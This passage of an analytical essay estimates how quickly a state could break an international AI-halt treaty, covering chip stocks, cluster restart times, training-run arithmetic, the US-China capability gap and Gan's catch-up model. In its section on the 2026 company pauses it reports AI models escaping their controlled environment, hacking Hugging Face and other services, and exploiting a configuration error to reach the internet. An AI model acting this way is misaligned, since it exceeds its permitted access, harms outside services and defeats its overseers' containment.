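| 80 to 100% | 0.7 | 2.1 |

Growth in computing power explains part of the speed-up, but even without that growth, the last fifth takes less than a sixth as long as the first. On these numbers, a halt at 80% would give almost no warning if the leader used all its chips to cheat.

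A hidden project would have far fewer chips. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a violator with a hundredth of the leader's starting research chips would work at a tenth of the speed. It would need about 21 months to finish from 80% and 53 months from 60%. With a tenth of the chips, those times fall to about 6.5 and 17 months. A ceiling at 80% misses the two-year target in both cases, although only narrowly in the first. A ceiling at 60% meets the target only if inspectors can keep the hidden project small.

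By the same equation, doubling the violator's chips would shorten its breakout time by 29%. To make up for this, governments would have to lower the ceiling from 80% to about 74%.

These figures illustrate the essay's argument but are not evidence for it, because Gan assumed the tenfold speed-up. If better AI did not speed up research at all, every fifth would take equally long on fixed chips. Progress could even slow down if the final steps towards danger were harder than the earlier ones. The meaning of "80% of the way" also depends on whether it refers to time or capability. After 80% of its 18 months, Gan's leader has covered only 44% of the capability scale. There is also no agreed scale on which to place a real model.

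The essay presents the speed-up as a difference from uranium, since having half the material for a bomb does not help anyone enrich the other half. That is true of the quantity of uranium, but the level of enrichment is much more like AI progress, because most of the work of reaching weapons grade is done at low enrichment levels. The Iran deal capped enrichment at 3.67%, far below weapons grade, which is the kind of ceiling the essay recommends.

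### How far the comparison with uranium holds

Inspectors can count chips much as they counted centrifuges, but nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would take. Experts' figures for the uranium needed for a bomb differ by a factor of about four, and the range for AI could be far wider. A site with 100,000 H100s would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month, one of 10^27 in nine or ten months, and one of 10^28 in about eight years. For Iran, estimators divided the work required by the country's capacity to do it. They cannot do the same for AI without an agreed quantity of computation, and this is the most damaging difference between the two cases.

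A second weakness of the analogy is that AI helps researchers build its successor, while enriched uranium does not help anyone build centrifuges. A violator's research could speed up during the breakout even without more chips, and outsiders could not detect this by counting hardware.

The existing stock of chips weakens the analogy too. To break out within a year, Iran would have needed more than a quarter of its centrifuges. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to particular companies and attributes another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. A thousand chips, enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month, are about one in 20,000 of the total.

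Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that existing chips make breakout time too short. If governments decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft treaty keeps the chips anyway, so that people can go on using today's AI.

On balance, the ease of copying model weights weakens the analogy with uranium. A state cannot duplicate a kilogram of uranium, but it can copy a model and hide the file, so no inspector can show that deleting the declared copy removed the last one. If every copy of a closed model really were gone, all potential violators would have to start further back, from the best published model, which the LessWrong author puts six to eight months behind the best closed ones.

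The Iran deal restricted a state that had never built a bomb. In an AI halt, both main parties already have frontier systems, and each must inspect the other but could also violate the agreement itself. An estimator therefore needs two breakout times, one for each party. This makes the calculation harder, but each side can respond to a violation by restarting its own development, an option the Iran deal's other parties lacked.

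The concentrated supply of new chips strengthens the analogy. The LessWrong author notes that most centrifuge components have at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier. By contrast, only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, producing about 60 a year at $200 million to $400 million each. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, and just three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track new chips from the factory onwards or halt production altogether. They consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today.

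Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, is more sceptical. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, he argues that nuclear arms control is a good model for AI rules but not for enforcing them. Inspectors cannot examine a model the way they examine a cascade of centrifuges, and the inputs to AI are spread across the world economy. Within a year of the United States tightening its chip controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone.

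Amir is right about models, since no inspection can establish how close a model is to a danger level. But chips are the most concentrated of the ingredients on Amir's list, and a known company's phone chips do not show that a state could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. The SMIC case suggests that a determined state can loosen foreign control over its supply. Supply controls also cannot remove chips that a state hid before the agreement began.

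Better chip tracking would improve every estimate, but the error that remains depends heavily on the finish line.

| Finish line | What estimators must measure | How wide the error is |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the training limit | Hidden chips, their speed, and the time needed to start training | Days or weeks once training is running |
| Drawing level with the leader | Both sides' models, the follower's hidden chips, and how much it learns from the leader | Months: 4.4 to 12 in Gan's model for the same six-month lead |
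| Opening a decisive lead | The violator's rate of progress and the size of lead that would be decisive | 0 to 18 months between equals in Gan's model, depending on the lead assumed |
| Reaching a danger level | The permitted level, hidden chips, the speed-up from AI, and where danger begins | Probably years; the LessWrong author allows for a threefold error, which is a guess |

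## Estimating how quickly each side could resume frontier training

Whichever endpoint an estimator chooses, the violator first has to restart frontier training. How long that takes depends largely on what governments did with the large computing clusters under the agreement. They could have switched the clusters off and left them in place, kept them running existing AI models under inspection, or dismantled them.

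A violator needs chips, a building with enough power and cooling, model weights to start from, training data and code, and a team that knows how to manage a very large run. It can work on most of these at the same time. If the staff can reassemble in two weeks but technicians need two months to reinstall the chips, training restarts after two months. Delays add up only where one job has to wait for another, such as when technicians cannot install chips until the building is finished.

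The table shows how long each ingredient would delay a state that breaks the agreement openly and hurries. The installation and construction times come from published data, and the other entries are rough judgements.

| | Idle but intact | Running permitted work under inspection | Dismantled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Days to weeks, to test the machines and replace failed parts | Days, to clear other work off the machines | Weeks to months to reinstall stored chips; longer to replace destroyed ones |
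| Building and power | None, if the site keeps its power supply | None | None if the building still stands; about 4 to 12 months for a new one |
| Weights | Hours | Hours | Hours if a copy survives; otherwise months of retraining |
| Data and code | Hours to days | Hours to days | Days to weeks, to adapt the code to a rebuilt cluster |
| Team | Days at first; perhaps months after a long halt | Days to weeks | Weeks to months |
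| Likely resumption time | Days to weeks, rising as the halt goes on | Days to weeks | One month to more than a year |

A government that kept copies of its weights, data and code could restore them within hours. Without the weights, it would have to use a published model or repeat the original training run. Staff are harder to keep. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, and a long halt would push many of them into other work. Both countries would start with enough of these researchers. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that as many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese in 2022.

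### The company pauses of 2026

The closest thing to a test of idle clusters came in 2026, when two American companies stopped part of their training and later restarted it. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their controlled environment and hacked the company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning usually follows the main training run. The model attempts tasks, and the training software adjusts its weights to favour whatever worked. OpenAI did not restart its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, after a longer pause during which it set stricter security requirements, according to its *Path to Astra*.

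In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems and repaired the flaws they found. Reinforcement learning resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic also paused some of its training during the summer and resumed most of it after several weeks.

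The restart itself took at most eleven days, and possibly much less, because OpenAI spent that time on repairs. For the first months of a halt, it is therefore reasonable to assume that a well-prepared developer with idle clusters would need at most two weeks to resume training.

The pauses are weak evidence of how quickly a lab could resume training after a longer halt. They were too short for anything to decay, and OpenAI kept its staff, its weights and its access to chips. After the first two weeks in August, it was already running smaller training jobs and evaluations. After five years of a treaty, some of the machines would have failed, their makers might no longer supply spare parts, and many of the engineers would have left. The pauses also mainly concerned reinforcement learning, which starts from a finished model, so they are weak evidence of how long it takes to begin a new main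 run on 100,000 chips, where engineers have to get the whole cluster working together.

Both companies chose when to stop and restart training, and neither had to deceive or expel inspectors. OpenAI also did not have to tell the public promptly. It announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Both companies are American, so their experience is a poor guide to a restart on Chinese chips.

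Another difference is that these companies always expected to resume. A state that planned to cheat would likewise keep its team together on permitted projects and its machines in working order, but a state that meant to keep the agreement would have less reason to pay for either. The pauses are therefore a better guide to how quickly a state could resume if it had prepared from the start than if it changed its mind years later.

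### Clusters under inspection

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let most large clusters keep running existing models, with inspectors on site. This does little to lengthen the resumption time, because the clusters would still be powered, cooled, maintained and staffed. To restart frontier training, the state would have to send the inspectors away, stop the chips' current work and load the training code.

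In the United States, a handful of companies would do most of the work of resuming frontier training. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, so the developers that have the training code already work closely with the companies that own the chips. The main harm would be to customers, who would lose AI services when companies switched chips to training.

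The training runs that the draft permits under monitoring could even help a violator by keeping its team in practice. Inspectors would check that these runs used only methods on an approved list, which would limit what the team could learn but still let it maintain its skills. After a long halt, an inspected cluster might therefore restart faster than one that had stood idle.

Some clusters would need changes first. Frontier training uses tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, but a cluster that serves customers can have weaker connections between chips because each request needs only a few of them. Technicians might have to rewire such a cluster before it could handle a large training run well, which could add weeks.

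Locks built into the chips could slow a restart further by blocking any training that inspectors had not approved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that good versions would take two to five years to develop, and they hope technicians could fit them to existing chips in another one or two. But that estimate assumes an attacker who fears getting caught. A state that had expelled the inspectors would not have that fear, and with the chips in its possession, it could take as long as it needed to break the locks. Until someone tests such locks against a state, an estimator should assume they add at most a modest delay.

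### Dismantled clusters

Dismantling the clusters delays resumption the most, but the length of the delay depends on what happens to the parts. If the chips go into storage and the building keeps its power supply, a violator only has to reinstall the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that new chips can take weeks or months to start operating in a data center after delivery, and reinstalling old ones would probably take about as long.

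If the building is also gone, construction time determines how soon training can resume. The record for building a frontier data center is about four months. Finke also cites an Epoch AI figure of 12 months for the fastest planned one-gigawatt site, which would use roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Both figures are for companies with willing suppliers and no need for secrecy, so most violators would take longer. A violator could avoid some of this work by taking over an ordinary data center with enough power and cooling.

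Destroying the chips would delay a restart only modestly if the factories that make them stay open. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, and that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. At those rates, Nvidia could produce enough chips to replace a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in less than two days and Huawei in about six weeks, though installing the chips would take longer than producing them in either case.

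Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, so Nvidia's output is not strictly American production. If the United States broke the agreement, it would need Taiwan's continued cooperation or a stockpile of chips. If governments closed the chip factories as well as destroying the existing chips, the delay could reach the decade or more that Scher and colleagues suggest.

### How long the training run takes

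The resumption time ends when the run begins. How long the run itself lasts follows from its size and the hardware:

duration = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it could perform each second if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the share of that speed chips achieve in practice, which is well below 100% because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. An H100's peak speed is about 10^15 operations a second, and 40% is a reasonable figure for utilisation.

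Suppose a frontier run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents performs 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second. At that speed, the run would take 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. A violator that wanted to finish within six months would need about 80,000 chips. The table applies the same formula to the limits in the draft treaty.

| Size of run | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
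|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (monitoring begins) | 18 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP (limit for post-training) | 6 months | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP (limit for new models) | 5 years | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (assumed frontier run) | About 2,500 years | 40 years | 4 years | 145 days |

Anyone may keep up to 16 H100-equivalents undeclared. That is too few to train a large new model quickly, but illegal post-training would be much faster. Someone with 16 chips and a published model could pass the 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training in six months. To make post-training as slow as training a new model, the authority would have to cut the allowance to one or two chips, which many universities and small companies would exceed.

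Scher and colleagues state that a run of 10^22 FLOP on 16 H100s would take around a week, whereas the formula gives 18 days. Their figure requires almost perfect utilisation if the chips use 16-bit numbers, the format the draft uses to define an H100's speed. An H100 processes 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, about twice as fast. A developer who trained with them at 40% utilisation would finish the run in nine days, which is closer to Scher and colleagues' figure. Training with 8-bit numbers would halve every duration in the table, so an estimator who assumes 16-bit training could overstate the warning time by a factor of two.

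The table also shows that the legal limit is far below the frontier. A thousand hidden chips would break the limit on new models within a month but would need 40 years for a frontier run. Even 10,000 would need four years, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites of about that size. A small secret site is therefore more useful for improving an existing model, or for exploiting better algorithms, than for repeating the largest runs of 2026.

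Spreading a run over many small sites would make each site harder to notice, but the chips would spend more time waiting for data from elsewhere. If utilisation fell from 40% to 10%, a run at the legal limit on 1,000 chips would take 116 days instead of 29. The draft is meant to prevent such splitting by counting chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are.

### Chips in the United States and China

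Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power chip makers have supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. China's share is hard to estimate because some chips were smuggled in and Chinese companies rent others abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) counted each source separately.

| Source of China's computing power | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
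|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A companion article worked backwards from the computing power Chinese models need for training and use, and reached almost the same total. This gives the estimate some support, but ChinaTalk claims only that it is right to within a factor of ten. The estimate also goes out of date quickly. ChinaTalk compared it with a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, and Nvidia alone is expected to produce more than that in 2026.

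In an open breakout, China would probably lose its rented chips, because the countries that host them could cut off access. Its remaining 1.8 million chips would be enough for 18 clusters of 100,000. Both countries therefore have enough chips to start a frontier run, and either could probably start one within weeks if its clusters were intact.

The difference in hardware matters more after the restart. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and would need about six months for a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest. This implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents and would finish the same run in less than two weeks at the same utilisation. The comparison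 somewhat overstates the American site's advantage, because utilisation tends to fall as clusters grow.

It may overstate Horinger's speed even more. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. If these software problems cut utilisation at Horinger to 20%, the run would take a year. Nobody has published measured utilisation for a frontier run there, so estimates should use a range of values.

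New production would widen the American advantage in a long breakout. Huawei's output in 2026 comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's. Google's chips add to the imbalance. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice what Huawei will make in the whole year. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis projecting that Huawei's output will fall to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter export controls, but Epoch AI's independent estimates also show a large American lead.

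Huawei's total also overstates what China could add to a training run by itself. Half of the 1.5 million chips are a version with slower memory, designed for one stage of running finished models. About a third depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers brought in. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory to stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. At 1% of Nvidia's 2026 output, replacing a destroyed cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would take five months instead of six weeks.

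Analysts disagree about what limits Chinese chip production. Epoch AI thinks memory is the main constraint, whereas Chan points to the processor factories, which lack the most advanced lithography machines. Their operators aim to raise output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. If Epoch AI is right, many of the extra processors would be unusable until more memory was available, and China's ability to rebuild would improve more slowly than those plans suggest.

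By allowing chip exports, the United States could increase China's computing power faster than Chinese factories can. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Any chips that arrived before a halt agreement would still be available to a violator afterwards.

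### Restarting in secret

A covert violator cannot use the clusters that inspectors watch, so it needs chips that its government never declared. In China, the most obvious source is smuggled chips, which do not appear in Chinese purchase records the way legal imports do. Epoch AI leaves them out of its count of Chinese-owned chips and estimates separately that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. At the median, a secret cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would take 1.5% of the smuggled chips, and one of 100,000 would take 15%.

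A state with smuggled chips may not be able to train on them right away. The chips may be spread among many companies, and the state would have to collect them without alerting people who might talk, which could easily take longer than installing them. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips if they broke down, and it is unclear how well other engineers could repair them.

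American companies can buy the same chips legally, so a secret American project would have to divert them from a known owner or buy through companies missing from the register. If each government hid 1.5% of the computing power on its soil, the share in the Plan A team's estimate, China would have about 27,000 H100-equivalents and the United States, with its larger stock, about 216,000, based on the counts from early 2026. A frontier run would take the Chinese project 18 months and the American one ten weeks. However, Scher and colleagues consider sites with more than 100,000 chips hard to hide, so the American project would have to split its chips between sites, which would lower utilisation and lengthen the run.

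A hidden site also needs power. Horinger supplies its machines with 170 megawatts, so at the same efficiency 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 21 megawatts, not counting cooling. A factory or an existing data center could plausibly account for that much electricity, but the power used by a cluster ten times as large would be much harder to explain.

How soon secret training could begin depends mainly on when the state prepared the site. If it installed the chips before the agreement, it could start within days. If it began preparing the site afterwards, it would need at least four months, the time taken by the fastest open construction, and probably much longer, unless it could use a building that already had enough power. Scher and colleagues think large secret AI facilities probably do not exist yet but may appear as governments come to see AI as strategically important.

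The draft treaty gives each state 120 days after it takes effect to find its clusters, move them to declared sites and register them. The fastest frontier data center took about as long to build. A state that started building a secret site on the first day could, at record speed, have it ready when its first register was due. From then on, it could resume frontier training within days, even if every chip on the register was where the government said it was.

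## Calculating how a smaller gap shortens the warning

A follower that has restarted frontier training still has to close the capability gap with the halted leader. How long that takes depends on how wide the gap is and how fast the follower would move once the leader stopped. Several organisations have measured the gap, but nobody has measured a follower's speed behind a halted leader because no leader has ever halted.

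### How far China is behind

The longest series comes from Epoch AI, which combines many test results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model released so far and calculates how long ago the best American model had the same score, treating differences of up to one point as a tie. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average. The lag ranged from four to 14 months and peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4. Finke assumes that the seven-month lead will continue, and notes that governments' incentives on entering an agreement may depend sensitively on the size of that lead.

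Estimates from 2026 disagree about whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is a reasonable estimate of China's lag. In April, the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and judged that the gap was widening. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, an index from the independent company Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap.

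NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The Decoder cites the same figure alongside tests of hacking ability, so the figure may describe cyber tasks better than general ability.

In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as the end of the American advantage. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that the model ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index that month, but had fallen to ninth by September as newer American models overtook it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment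 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was significantly worse than the latest frontier models at hacking. The blogger thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that it was at least four months behind overall, and most likely six.

By late November, the gap seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that it could reach nine months because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and American developers had strengthened their defences against distillation. A month earlier, Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap at only 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. That figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single benchmark and does not show how many months it would take to close the 2.3-point difference.

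Even a lag measured in months can be misleading, because the frontier does not advance at a constant speed. At the end of 2025, the best American model in Epoch AI's data scored almost nine points more than the best Chinese one, and no Chinese model had yet overtaken OpenAI's o3, which was eight months old. In 2026, the average gap between open and closed models was nearly as wide, at eight points, but the lag was only four months. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by an average of 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. The shorter lag therefore seems to reflect faster recent progress at the frontier more than a narrower gap in ability. This should not reassure the leader, because a follower that keeps pace with a faster leader must also be improving faster.

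Public tests may also overstate the follower's abilities. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that many developers buy training data aimed at the benchmarks where they are behind, and suggests that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, is probably narrower than its American rivals. thezvi thinks Kimi K3 probably does better on benchmarks than in practical use and is partly a product of distillation.

The greatest uncertainty comes from unreleased models. A halt would freeze the best models that exist, including unreleased ones, but all of these estimates rely on released models. In June 2026, the US government was still debating how to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). If American developers held back their best models for three months while Chinese developers released theirs at once, a measured lag of seven months would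 mean a true lag of ten. Chinese developers could also hold models back, and a government that planned to cheat would have a good reason to make them do so. Four to nine months is a reasonable range for the measured lag, but the true lag could be shorter or longer.

### How a six-month lead can give a year's warning

In a November 2026 working paper, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a model to convert a gap of this kind into a catch-up time. Gan then uses the result to calculate how much monitoring an agreement would need. Anthropic's Claude helped derive the algebra and write the code, and Gan reports checking all of its output. The central formula is short enough to check by hand.

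The main example starts from two judgements by the AI Futures Project, that the follower is about six months behind and that it would need about 12 months to catch a halted leader. The 12 months is therefore an input to the model. The model adds a description of a follower for which both judgements would be true.

The follower in this model makes progress in two ways. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, written a. Diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains, written δ. If G is the remaining gap, then after the leader halts

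monthly reduction in the gap = a + δG

If the gap on the first day is 100 points, a is 3.4 points and δ is 13.3%, the follower starts by closing 3.4 + 13.3 = 16.7 points a month. Until that day it was keeping pace with the leader, so the leader was also moving at 16.7 points a month. The raw lead is therefore six months, the time since the leader passed the follower's present level.

Diffusion contributes 13.3% of the current gap, so its contribution shrinks as the gap narrows, while the contribution from own research stays the same. The table shows the gap through the year.

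| Months after the halt | Gap remaining | Closed per month by own research | Closed per month by diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

At its original speed, the follower would have caught up in month 6. Instead, it still has 31 points to go and is moving at less than half that speed.

The general formula comes from solving the equation for the gap after t months. If G₀ is the gap on the first day,

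G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The catch-up time, T*, is the value of t at which this reaches zero:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

u is the ratio of progress from diffusion to progress from own research on the day of the halt. Here, diffusion adds 13.3 points a month and own research adds 3.4, so u is 3.9 and T* is ln(4.9) ÷ 0.133, or 12 months.

Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead removes the units in which the gap is measured:

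T* / raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

If the follower learns nothing from the leader, u is zero and the ratio is 1, so a six-month lead gives six months' warning. The ratio rises as the follower depends more on diffusion, and reaches 2 when diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress.

Gan works backwards from an assumed catch-up time of 12 months to estimate how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. The share is 58% for a raw lead of eight months, 80% for six months, and 94% for four months. These percentages follow from the assumed 12 months, and nobody has measured the true share. In Gan's full model, the follower's own research also speeds up as it gains chips and better AI, so a slightly lower diffusion rate of 10.6% a month produces the same catch-up time.

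### The effect of a smaller gap

The table shows how the catch-up time from the simple formula changes with the gap on the day of the halt. The follower's research and diffusion rates stay at the values that gave 12 months. The middle column assumes the leader moved at the same steady speed as before.

| Capability gap | Months since the leader was at the follower's level | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
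| Twice as wide | 12 | 16.4 months |
| As in the main example | 6 | 12.0 months |
| Half as wide | 3 | 8.2 months |
| A quarter as wide | 1.5 | 5.1 months |

Halving the gap shortens the leader's warning time by less than a third. A follower that starts 100 points behind covers the first 50 in 3.8 months, with a lot of help from diffusion, and the other 50 in 8.2 months. A follower that starts 50 points behind skips only the faster half, so it still needs 8.2 months to catch up.

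These figures would be too optimistic if the gap narrowed because the follower had become a better researcher, since its own research would then be faster and it would close the remaining gap sooner. A safer method is to start from the measured lag and vary the assumed share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion. The next table shows the results of doing this with the ratio formula, for a follower that was keeping pace with the leader and has all its chips available.

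| Raw lead | No diffusion | Half from diffusion | 80% from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.0 months | 5.5 months | 8.0 months |
| 7 months | 7.0 months | 9.7 months | 14.1 months |
| 9 months | 9.0 months | 12.5 months | 18.1 months |

The warning could last from four to 18 months. Increasing diffusion from zero to 80% doubles it, which is almost as large an effect as moving from the lowest measured lag to the highest. Better benchmarks would therefore remove only part of the uncertainty about the warning's length.

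### A follower with more chips of its own

A follower can also be six months behind for different reasons. It may have few chips and copy a great deal, or have nearly as many chips as the leader and do its own research. Gan compares several followers with the same six-month lag. In the first four rows, the follower is also moving at the same speed when the halt begins.

| Progress from diffusion | Speed of own research, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time |
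|---|---|---|
| 81% (main example) | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 months |
| None, with the leader's computing power | 1.00 | 4.4 months |

The follower in the main example may be too weak to represent China. Its own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace, which would take only 1.7% of the leader's chips under Gan's square-root rule linking chips to research speed. By Epoch AI's count, China has received about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States since 2022. Under the same rule, its own research should run at about 37% of the American pace. Interpolating between the rows of the table gives a catch-up time of about eight months.

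This correction is rough because Chinese developers lose some computing power to immature software, and because a national total does not show how many chips are used for research. Still, the model's rule suggests that 12 months is on the high side if China uses all its chips.

For a follower that gets no help from diffusion, Gan derives a separate formula. If it breaks the agreement on the first day,

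T = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL)) / κ]

L is the follower's lag, measured in months of the leader's full-speed progress. κ (kappa) is the follower's research capacity as a fraction of the leader's. Under the square-root rule, a follower with a quarter of the leader's chips has a κ of one half. γ (gamma) is the growth rate of research capacity. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every 12 months and γ is 0.058 per month.

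The formula essentially divides the amount of research the follower must do by the follower's research speed. A follower six months behind must repeat the leader's last six months of research. The leader did that research with fewer chips than it has now, so it would take only 5.1 months at today's research capacity. A follower with as much computing power as the leader can finish sooner, in 4.4 months, because its stock of chips keeps growing while it works.

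Different lags and amounts of computing power give the following catch-up times, all calculated from Gan's formula.

| Lag | Equal computing power | 10% of the leader's | 1% of the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.9 months | 2.8 months | 7.7 months |
| 3 months | 2.6 months | 7.1 months | 16.5 months |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 11.3 months | 23.7 months |
| 12 months | 7.0 months | 16.4 months | 31.0 months |

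A rival that cheated openly with as many chips as the leader would give less warning than the length of its lag, while a small covert project would give much more. With a six-month lag, a project with 10% of the leader's computing power would need about 11 months to catch up, and one with 1% would need about 24.

Both figures assume that the violator doubles its hidden computing power every six months. But a covert project may be limited to the chips it started with. The time is then 5.1 months divided by κ, which gives 16 months for a project with 10% of the leader's computing power and 51 months for one with 1%. Inspectors who cannot find an existing site could therefore still gain a lot of time by stopping new chips from reaching it.

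The table's percentages refer to computing power used for research, so only research chips count when the table is applied to real stocks. If China hid 1.5% of its computing power, the hidden project would have about 27,000 H100-equivalents, compared with an American total of about 14.4 million. Gan's leader uses half its chips for research, so the project would have about 0.4% as many research chips as the leader. If it started six months behind and added no chips, it would need about seven years to catch up.

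However, American chips belong to competing companies that do not pool their research. If the developer with the best model had a tenth of the American total, the same hidden project would have almost 4% as many research chips as that developer and would need a little over two years. Anyone making the estimate has to decide which comparison is right. Gan's model treats each country as a single developer.

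### Whether diffusion fades

In the main example, half of the warning time comes from the assumption that diffusion slows as the gap closes. If diffusion continued at its original rate, the follower would close the gap by 16.7 points a month and catch up in six months instead of 12.

The assumption is plausible because a follower that has nearly caught up has little left to copy. Distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, as Chan told Congress.

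Kimi K3's uneven results fit this view. It rivalled American models at some coding tasks but was far behind at hacking, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason. If copying stopped working altogether in month 6, with 31 points still to go, the follower would need nine more months instead of six.

However, diffusion depends on access as well as on the width of the gap. A halted leader would probably keep selling access to its existing models, so a follower could collect those models' answers as quickly in the tenth month as in the first. Plan A would also make research transparent during its pause, which could speed up diffusion. In the simple formula, doubling the diffusion rate cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2.

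Good evidence shows that diffusion takes place, but not how much of China's progress depends on it. In September 2026, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation of American models, according to The Korea Times. Chan agrees that such campaigns are serious but argues that they don't fully explain China's progress, because Chinese laboratories have also published genuine innovations.

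The history of the gap cannot show how much a follower relies on its own research and how much on diffusion. In Gan's equations, the gap settles at (v − a) / δ while the leader moves at a steady speed v. A follower with weak research and rapid diffusion can therefore trail by the same distance as one with stronger research and slower diffusion. The two would behave differently only after the leader stopped.

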